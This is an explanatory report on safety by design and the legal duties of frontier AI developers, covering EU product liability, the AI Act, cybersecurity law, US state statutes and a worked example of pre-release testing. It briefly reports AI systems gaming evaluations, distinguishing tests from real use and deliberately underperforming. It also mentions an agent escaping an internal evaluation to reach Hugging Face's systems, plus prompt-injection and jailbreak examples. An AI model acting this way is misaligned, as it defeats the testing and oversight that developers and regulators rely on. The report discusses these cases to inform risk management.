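# Safety by design for frontier AI models: product liability, critical infrastructure security and misuse prevention

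## What safety by design means for a frontier AI model

Safety by design means setting safety requirements before a product exists and meeting them mainly through the product's design rather than through warnings or later repairs. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. For such a model, safety by design means that the developer decides what the model must not do, and builds the means to prevent it, before training and release.

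Much of the law depends on the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turns an input into an output. The system is the product around it, including an interface, tools such as web search, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. One model can be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's scheduling software. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is the provider, and an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful use or behaviour less likely or less damaging. The location of a safeguard matters because a filter in the provider's system has no effect on a copy of the model that runs on someone else's computers.

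### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn of it

Safety engineers rank protective measures, and European law states the ranking most plainly for machines. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2023) requires a manufacturer to take three steps "in the order given": eliminate hazards through design or, where it cannot, minimise the risk; take protective measures against whatever remains; and tell users about the risk that is left. For example, if a woodworking machine could throw a piece of wood at its operator, the manufacturer first tries to design a machine that cannot throw wood. If that proves impossible, it makes sure that the flying piece hits nobody, for instance by adding a screen. Instructions in the manual about where to stand come last and cannot replace the screen.

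*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes the reasoning behind this ranking from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. A protection inherent in the product's design will probably keep working, but even a good guard can break or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions.

A product designed for safety can still carry some risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the design must come as close to it as possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, gives the example of a nuclear plant, where some risk of a radiological spill always remains because the hazard is part of how the plant works. Regulators, users and developers must then decide how much of this risk to tolerate.

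The EU's AI Act contains the same ranking. *Article 9*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then to control the risks they cannot remove, then to supply information and, where appropriate, training. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act specifies, such as recruitment. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, so Article 9 affects a frontier model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system.

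### "Secure by design" in software

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2023) applied a version of this idea to software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies objected to software companies' old habit of shipping products, fixing security flaws later and leaving customers to install the patches at their own expense. They asked manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open and accountable about flaws, and to make security a responsibility of senior executives. They wanted protection to come with the product at no extra charge, like the seatbelts in a new car.

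One technical recommendation shows how close this is to the engineers' ranking, which puts removing a hazard ahead of guarding against it. Many security holes arise when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Some programming languages prevent most such errors, and the agencies wanted manufacturers to use those languages wherever possible. They said techniques that leave the errors in place but make them harder to exploit were helpful for old code but "insufficient to be viewed as secure-by-design".

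That October, CISA (2023) announced an update, joined by more countries, that also covered makers of AI systems and models. According to the full text, on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* page, the three principles apply to all AI systems, though some practices may need modification. The advice was never binding. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that about 300 firms had signed a voluntary pledge by the time Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the initiative, left the agency in April 2025. CISA's acting director told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency's approach would evolve but that it remained committed to the principles.

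A footnote in the April 2023 version of the guidance defines "safety" as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. An AI model could therefore meet every recommendation and still help a customer break into someone else's network.

### Why the ranking is harder to apply to a general-purpose model

A machine maker starts by listing the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of a general chatbot cannot complete such a list. Ziosi and colleagues describe the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, OpenAI's ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Developers test many of their controls on short exchanges, and a test of any one chat might well have missed the pattern.

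Another difficulty is that the same capability serves attack and defence. A model that can help an engineer find and patch a flaw in a hospital's software can also help an extortionist find that flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that removing all such knowledge from the training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness for legitimate security work. A saw guard works because hands and wood reach the blade from different places, but a model's safeguards can't always rely on a similar difference between requests, because a defender and an attacker can ask for the same thing in the same words.

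Developers also do not specify most of what a model can do. Its abilities come from training, and some are unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that becomes able to help with a harmful synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem by itself. A model could still gain that ability if its developer had filtered every document about weapons out of the training data. The developer cannot remove the ability by taking out a single part, as an engineer could with a hazard in a machine.

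Finally, other people build on the model after its release. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but research summarised by the Frontier Model Forum found that harmful fine-tuning can rapidly undo this training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. The original developer cannot stop this if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

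These difficulties partly reverse the engineers' ranking, because the built-in protection that is dependable in a machine is often less certain in a frontier model than measures added later. Ziosi and colleagues order AI safeguards by depth, from the training data to the model's behaviour, the surrounding system and finally society at large. Filtering the training data comes closest to inherently safe design. There is some evidence that it works for complex scientific knowledge, and less for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment, because they can implement and assess those more reliably.

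Safeguards are not dependable either. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models then in use from seven companies. This is a good reason to use several layers of safeguards, but not to give up on removing dangerous abilities. A developer that could have left out a dangerous ability with little downside will have trouble defending a decision to keep it and add a filter.

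### Malfunction, misuse and outside attack

Harm can arise in different ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another. For example, a hospital might let an AI assistant read its email and run commands on its network.

- **Malfunction.** A member of staff asks the assistant to clear out old files, and it deletes next week's operating list.
- **Misuse.** A person elsewhere uses the same model to write ransomware and locks the hospital's records. The model worked as its developer trained it to work, and the hospital's own assistant played no part.
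- **Outside attack.** A stranger sends the hospital an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant carries out as though they came from staff. A thief who copies the weights from the provider's servers also belongs here.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI somewhat differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Treating attacks on the model as a separate route to harm helps with questions of liability and security, because the victim may be the provider or the deployer.

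Malfunctions can involve an AI system's actions as well as its answers. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety* that agents can find methods and take actions that nobody anticipated or authorised, as recent incidents showed.

In this report, "misuse" means a person using a working model for a harmful purpose. The Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". That definition covers a tired worker who reaches past a guard, but it is less clear whether it covers a criminal who plans an attack.

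The routes overlap. Someone who steals the weights will probably misuse the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into complying with a request it should refuse. It defeats a safeguard to reach an ability that works properly, so it makes most sense to count it as misuse. But the victim may argue that a safeguard so easy to defeat was itself a fault in the product, and the case would then be about the developer's design rather than the criminal's conduct.

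### Three bodies of law

Product liability compensates people hurt by defective products. Security law for critical infrastructure covers services whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, health care, transport and communications. Duties to prevent misuse are newer and more scattered, and fall mostly on companies whose models or platforms other people could use to cause harm.

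| | Product liability | Critical infrastructure security law | Duties to prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People whom a defective product injures, or whose property it damages | Everyone who depends on the service | Possible victims of crime and manipulation, and the public at large |
| Whom it binds | Manufacturers, including software makers in the EU, and sometimes importers and sellers | Operators of the service and, largely through them, their suppliers | Providers of the most capable models, and large online platforms |
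| When it acts | After harm, though the prospect of paying can change a design earlier | Before harm, with reports to the authorities once an incident occurs | Before release and during use, with reports after serious incidents |
| Who enforces it | The injured person, in a civil court | Sector regulators and national cybersecurity authorities | In the EU chiefly the European Commission; in the US chiefly state attorneys general |
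| What follows a breach | Compensation and, in some US cases, punitive damages | Orders to correct the failure, and fines | Fines and, in the EU, possible orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm that its defective product caused, even if the company was not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

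Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. In a negligence case, the parties therefore argue about the company's conduct, meaning what it knew, tested and decided.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies this definition to software. US states use related but different tests, and courts in many states consider whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost.

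The approaches in the table's columns sometimes support each other, but they can also conflict. A water company with its own security duties has good reason to question an AI supplier before it buys, and the October 2023 guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre page urges customers to ask vendors hard questions. But if a provider writes a frank assessment of a model's dangers for a regulator, an injured person's lawyer will want to use it in court.

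### What to build and what to show

Lu and Bengio propose a layered architecture that combines supervision of the model itself, controls over the software and tools around it, independent verification, and monitoring while the system runs. They include the means of producing evidence in this architecture. A developer that waits until after an accident to collect evidence may find that the system never recorded what a court or regulator needs to know.

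It is harder to show that the resulting model is safe enough. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed this method for mature technologies, and that it cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Testing has also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

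A dated record of a developer's decisions carries more weight than a clean test result. The record shows which hazards the developer considered, which it tried to remove, where it settled for a guard and why, and who accepted the remaining risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks for reasons of this kind. For each hazard, the developer has to work out what it must build and what it must be able to show a court, a regulator or a customer.

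## Deciding which duties apply to a model, a product and a company

One set of model weights can fall under quite different laws, depending on how its developer supplies it. A developer can work out its position by asking five questions in order:

1. Is it supplying a model, a system, or a component of someone else's product?
2. Does it supply this commercially, and has anyone else altered it since?
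3. Does the model or the company exceed a threshold of capability, computing power or revenue?
4. Where does the company sell it, and when did it first do so there?
5. Does the customer run critical infrastructure?

A fact that decides whether one law applies may have no effect under another. For example, a developer that gives its software away outside any commercial activity may be exempt from EU product liability, but it must still meet the AI Act's duties if its model is capable enough.

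### A model, a system or a component

The AI Act also separates a model from the system built around it. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model also carries systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider has these duties even if other companies build the finished product.

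The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), requires manufacturers to secure "products with digital elements" against attack. These products are hardware and software that a company puts on the EU market. The Act covers a hosted service only if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. For example, if a phone app needs its maker's own servers, the Act covers those servers too.

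Suppose a small company sells an app that sends every question to another firm's frontier model. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the app is a product with digital elements. The model is a cloud service that the app's seller did not design, and the Act leaves such services to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The Act's security rules therefore cover the app but not the model that answers the questions.

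Article 4 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Recital 13, in the explanatory preamble, adds that software counts whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or as a service. A model that customers reach over the internet can therefore be a product for liability purposes even though it is only a service under the Cyber Resilience Act.

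### Whether a bare model is a product

Lawyers can argue either way about whether a bare model, meaning the weights without an interface, filters or other software, is a product. The case for treating it as one starts from Article 4, which includes software without defining or limiting it. Recital 13 gives AI systems as one example in an open list of software and says that a software developer "should be treated as a manufacturer". It includes AI system providers among these developers but does not limit the group to them.

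The opposing case relies on the same recital, which refers to AI *system* providers within the meaning of the AI Act. The AI Act distinguishes systems from models, and the legislators knew of that distinction but did not mention model providers. The recital also excludes information from the definition of a product, including the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software". A file of weights is a list of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it, so a developer could argue that it has published information rather than a product.

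The Directive counts digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers, as products because they contain the functional information needed to make an object. This gives some support to treating model weights as products, since weights also control what a machine does. But the legislators thought it necessary to include manufacturing files by name, which suggests that other files do not qualify automatically.

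The argument for product status is much stronger for a hosted model than for a downloaded weights file. A provider that runs the model on its own servers supplies working software, which recital 13 covers. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so a court could still find that the broad word "software" in Article 4 covers a weights file alone. No court has settled the point, because the new rules apply only from December 2026.

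The dispute over whether a model is software often won't matter, because the Directive also makes component manufacturers liable. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so a model can qualify without being software. If a company builds another company's defective model into its product and the model makes the product defective, an injured person can claim against both companies.

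Whether a model is itself a product matters when someone connects it to another product without that product manufacturer's consent. For example, a homeowner might download a model and let it control a heating system without the heating manufacturer's consent. Under recital 36, the homeowner can claim against the maker of a component only if the component is itself a product. Whether the homeowner has any claim against the model's developer under the Directive could therefore depend on whether the model alone counts as a product.

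Even a clear answer on product status would not help every victim. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for purely financial loss. A business that loses money because of a faulty model must rely on its contract or national law, including negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such negligence claims easier, with rules on access to evidence and a presumption about causation. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

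### Commercial supply and free software

The Product Liability Directive covers whatever a company supplies as part of its business, even if the customer pays nothing. A free chatbot that brings in paying subscribers therefore counts as a commercial product.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The source code must be open, and anyone must be free to run, study, change and redistribute the software. Many open-weight models may not qualify, because developers often release the weights without the training code or data, and some licences restrict who may use the model or for what purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for instance, required companies with very large user bases to ask for separate permission.

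It is harder to say when a free release is commercial. Recital 14 of the Product Liability Directive gives two examples of commercial supply: charging a price, and asking for personal data that the developer uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals also include a developer that offers a software platform through which it makes money from other services. If a frontier company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, the release looks commercial under the Act's reasoning. A claimant would urge a court to read the Directive in the same way, but the Directive does not settle the matter.

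If the exemption does apply, a manufacturer that builds the exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the original developer is not. A company that adopts a free model should therefore test it as though it had written the model itself, since it may have nobody to share the compensation with.

The AI Act has a narrower concession, which lets the provider of a free and open-source general-purpose model skip some of the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. A non-profit laboratory could therefore be exempt from product liability for a frontier model and still have to give the Commission a full risk assessment.

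### When changing a model makes someone its manufacturer

A company that fine-tunes a model may take over the manufacturer's liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, this happens when the company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially. Product safety law may already define a substantial modification for the product in question. If it doesn't, the change must meet both of these conditions:

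- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee; and
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A company that fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about electricity bills in a friendlier tone has probably created no new hazard, so this change doesn't make it the manufacturer. If it trains the same model to recommend doses of medicine, it has changed the model's purpose and added a serious hazard. It can still escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This may be difficult with a neural network, because fine-tuning can change behaviour well outside the subject of the new examples.

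A careful developer will foresee that others may fine-tune away the model's refusals, and will record this in its initial risk assessment. Anyone who makes that change can then argue that the developer foresaw it, so the modification was not substantial and the developer remains the only manufacturer. A developer with a less thorough assessment would be better protected against this argument, but would probably do worse when a court asked whether its design was safe.

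A modification falls within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A provider that sells fine-tuning on its own servers will struggle to argue that the resulting modification was outside its control. An open-weight licence also permits modification, and a claimant could argue that this is authorisation. Recital 18 supports the opposite view for connections between products, since merely making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent, but it does not address licences that allow others to modify the product itself.

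An upgrade by the original manufacturer can also substantially modify a product. Under recital 40, the upgraded product then counts as supplied on the day of the change, so the ten-year period after which claims normally expire starts again.

The AI Act applies a different test to companies that modify a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rough guide, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few fine-tuning projects use nearly that much. The company that added medical dosing could therefore be a manufacturer under liability law while the original developer kept all the AI Act's duties for the model.

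### Compute, capability and revenue

The AI Act's category of systemic risk depends on a model's capability, which is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its number of business users.

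California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. Every developer of a model above that threshold has some duties to publish information and report incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall into the EU's category but not California's.

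New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has thresholds similar to those in California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and a developer needs to check whether it meets each state's definitions. Each state's courts, not these laws, decide whether a model is a product in an American injury case.

Federal law could pre-empt, or displace, the state statutes. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply with the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and changes none of these thresholds. Signing it is not a defence to a claim under California law.

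### The place and date of first supply

A company based outside the EU is subject to the Product Liability Directive if it supplies its product in the EU. The injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out certain tasks. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative for the purposes of that Act, and recital 37 of the Directive suggests that this appointment can also make the representative liable for defects. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine whether these representatives should have to carry insurance, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

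Whether the new rules apply depends on when the product first reached the EU market, not on when the injury happened. As first published, the Directive covered products supplied after 9 December 2026 and the 1985 directive continued to cover those supplied before that date, so neither covered products supplied on 9 December itself. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that an official correction (corrigendum) closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

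A chatbot launched in October 2026 thus starts under the old rules but may not stay under them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive supports this only for substantial changes, so a routine security patch should not be enough, though replacing the model behind the chatbot might well be.

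Each member state must also write the Directive into national law. By August 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to Reed Smith. Germany published its act on 27 October. Latvia had not published a draft in August, but its parliament adopted an act on 29 October that expressly covers AI systems, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces*. Sweden's government put forward its proposal on 20 August, according to Regeringskansliet's *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter* (2026). In Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had published no draft by 4 December, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the responsible department still expected to meet the deadline.

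Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country that has missed the deadline implements the Directive, its courts must apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The national laws should be nearly identical, since the Directive lets member states be stricter or more lenient only where it gives them a choice. One difference already is the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Finland's draft omits it, while most other published drafts keep it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. This defence could help the developer of a model with unexpected abilities, so the country of sale may affect the outcome of a claim.

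In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's older rules. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report. Northern Ireland must implement the EU Directive under the Windsor Framework, its special trading arrangement with the EU. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that it had made no significant progress by September. A software company could therefore face different liability rules in Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

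The table gives the main dates as of early December 2026. They reflect the EU's Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies or changes |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | National laws under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive were due to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties began for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier law took effect |
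| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive applies to products first supplied from this day (corrected wording: "after 8 December"). Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany and Latvia have adopted national laws |
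| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the EU market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in infrastructure (postponed from 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties begin |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (postponed from 2 August 2027) |

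### Customers that run critical infrastructure

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, along with some smaller ones. They must manage risks to their networks, including those from suppliers. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is narrower. Each member state identifies the operators whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services, and those operators must prepare for hazards such as floods, sabotage and terrorism.

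A developer that sells a model to such an operator does not become an operator itself, but the customer will pass many of its requirements on to the developer by contract. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows member states to require operators to use products with stronger security than the general market requires. A power company could therefore be barred from using a product that the developer may lawfully sell to anyone.

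NIS2 may also apply to a developer, regardless of who its customers are. The directive covers medium-sized and large providers of cloud computing services in the EU, including software as a service. A frontier company that sells access to a hosted model probably fits that description.

### One model supplied in four ways

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and first releases it in the EU in January 2027. The model's training compute exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the compute and the company's revenue exceed California's two thresholds. The resulting duties apply to the model and the company in all four forms below.

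A **paid API** lets a customer's software use the model. The company supplies hosted software, so it is very likely a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. If a customer builds the model into a product, the company is a component manufacturer and the customer is the manufacturer of the finished product. The API on its own is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act and inside NIS2.

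A company that offers **a consumer chatbot** provides a complete AI system, and recital 13 makes it hard to deny that the company is a manufacturer. Offering a free version doesn't change this. If people use the chatbot through the company's phone app, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the app and the servers it needs. The Act does not cover a website that gives access to the same chatbot but supports no other product.

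If a software firm builds an AI tool for a grid operator, the firm is the manufacturer and the model's developer supplies a component. If the operator builds the tool for its own use, the operator is the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The operator also has duties under NIS2 and perhaps under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If the tool acts as a safety component in the electricity supply, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027. If a defect in the tool caused a blackout, a person injured when their home ventilator stopped could claim for the injury, but a shop that only lost a day's sales could not claim.

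If the company releases the model's weights openly and for free, the AI Act's systemic-risk duties and California's law still apply in full. It is doubtful that the product liability exemption covers the company, because it has a large commercial business and may have released the weights to support it. A hospital software firm that builds the model into its own product takes on liability for that product whether or not the exemption applies. A hobbyist who removes the refusals and posts the result for free, outside any business, probably takes on no liability. If a criminal then uses the altered copy, the victim's best remaining argument may be that the original company released the weights commercially and should have made the refusals harder to remove.

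## Setting safety requirements before training and recording the evidence

The AI Act does not prescribe a method for assessing and reducing systemic risk, but the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies one. The Code divides the work on safety and security into ten commitments, which apply only to providers that sign. Providers that do not sign can meet the Act's duties in another way. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the European Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

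### From a framework to a decision

A signatory first writes a framework, its standing plan for managing systemic risks. The framework sets out the levels of danger at which the company will act, the safeguards it will need at each level, when it will run extra tests, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its existing models has reached. This forecast is the most useful part for safety by design because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects to cross a level in eight months can start on them before training instead of waiting for a worrying test result.

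The signatory then identifies the risks. It must always consider these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
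- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives public mental health as an example, so a developer can't ignore a death like that of the 16-year-old ChatGPT user just because suicide is not among the four risks it names. The developer could still argue that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker chatbots pose the same danger, and a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

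For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, then estimates its probability and severity. It draws on past incidents, forecasts and tests of the model. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the likely attackers would. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

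The signatory compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier must add another. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, later improvements can add new ones, and attackers can defeat safeguards.

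A signatory may proceed if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and a separate commitment covers theft of the weights. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering outputs and limiting early access to vetted users, but it does not rank them. Machine makers must try to design out a hazard before adding a guard, whereas a signatory may skip that step if it can justify the remaining risk.

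Finally, the signatory explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the known limits of the safeguards. The signatory must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold.

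### What happens during development and before release

| Stage | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| During development | Run lighter tests at the trigger points in its framework, and add safeguards or deeper tests if the results call for them |
| Before release | Approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model and two weeks before release; complete the full assessment, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies; decide whether to proceed |
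| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report. The Office may allow up to 15 business days more if it receives an interim report |
| After release | Monitor the model, update the report when its reasoning weakens, and normally update it every six months for the company's most capable models |

The company chooses the trigger points for the lighter tests and must justify its choice. It can base the triggers on time, training compute, stages of development, or the people and tools that have access to the model. For example, it might test after every fourfold increase in compute, before staff start to use the model, and before the model first gets access to a network. The test before network access is particularly important, because a first serious test in the week before release may come too late. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of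 an internal evaluation in July 2026 and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Events that call for a full reassessment include a material change in the model's abilities or uses, a serious incident or near miss, and new research that casts doubt on the earlier tests. If the developer itself plans such a change, for example giving a released model a powerful new tool, it must finish the reassessment before customers receive the change.

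A developer can revise its framework at any time, even after a disappointing result, but it must record what it changed, when and why. It must also keep descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit on product liability claims, so a careful developer would count the retention period from the last such modification.

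### Turning a scenario into a requirement

A developer can test a scenario such as "the model helps an unskilled attacker disrupt a water utility" only after defining the attacker, what counts as help, and what counts as disruption. The developer might specify an attacker who has never worked with industrial equipment, uses an ordinary chatbot account, and has two weeks to stop the pumps of a small utility whose remote-access system is open to the internet.

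The table compares vague wording with requirements that the developer could set before training. The figures are illustrative because the Code contains none for this scenario.

| | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model gives significant help with attacks on infrastructure | In a trial with two groups of 100 novices, the group using the model without refusals stops a simulated plant's pumps at least 10 more times than the group using only a search engine |
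| Safeguard | Strong protections prevent misuse | Once the model reaches the threshold, the public version refuses to help attack water-control equipment, a filter checks its answers, and only vetted defenders get fuller access |
| Test | Experts probe the model for weaknesses | Outside testers spend 20 working days trying to make the public version complete the attack on an isolated copy of a plant |
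| Pass mark | The results show low risk | The testers make at least 299 attempts, and none succeeds |
| Decision-maker | Leadership reviews the findings | The chief risk officer approves or refuses release in writing, and only the board's risk committee can overrule the decision, with reasons |

If the attack worked 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer who sees no successes in 299 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

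That conclusion applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Attempts by one tester are rarely independent, and a criminal may find a method that no tester considered. Even a 1% success rate could be far too high if thousands of people tried. The developer can account for some of this in its safety margin, for instance by building the safeguards once the difference between the groups reaches five instead of ten.

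Trials with 200 people are slow and expensive, so a developer would probably run an automated version of the attack at each trigger point and recruit the novices only when the model started to do well at it.

The last row of the table goes further than the Code. One way for a large signatory to meet the Code's rules on responsibility involves assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development, but the Code does not give that executive the power to stop a release. If the developer does not decide in advance whether the executive has that power, an executive with worrying evidence may have to persuade the person in charge of the launch to stop it.

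### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

Developers can use a safety case to explain why a release is safe enough, which they cannot do with test results alone. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The Code does not require this format, but the justification in a Model Report has the same purpose.

In the water example, the main claim might be that releasing the chatbot does not materially increase the danger to water utilities. The developer could support this claim by showing that the model gives novices little help even without safeguards. Once the model crosses the capability threshold, that argument fails and the case depends on the refusals, the filter and account monitoring. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that defeats the filter, the developer can see which claim has lost its evidence and whether the others still support the conclusion.

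A safety case for the chatbot would not justify releasing the weights, since the filter would not cover downloaded copies. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about false confidence also applies, since a team that wants to launch has a reason to write a persuasive case. A reviewer with no stake in the launch should therefore look for an attack or assumption that would break the case.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

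An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it should have done. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit if its framework was too lenient, and a company with a harmless model could fail one because it skipped its own procedures.

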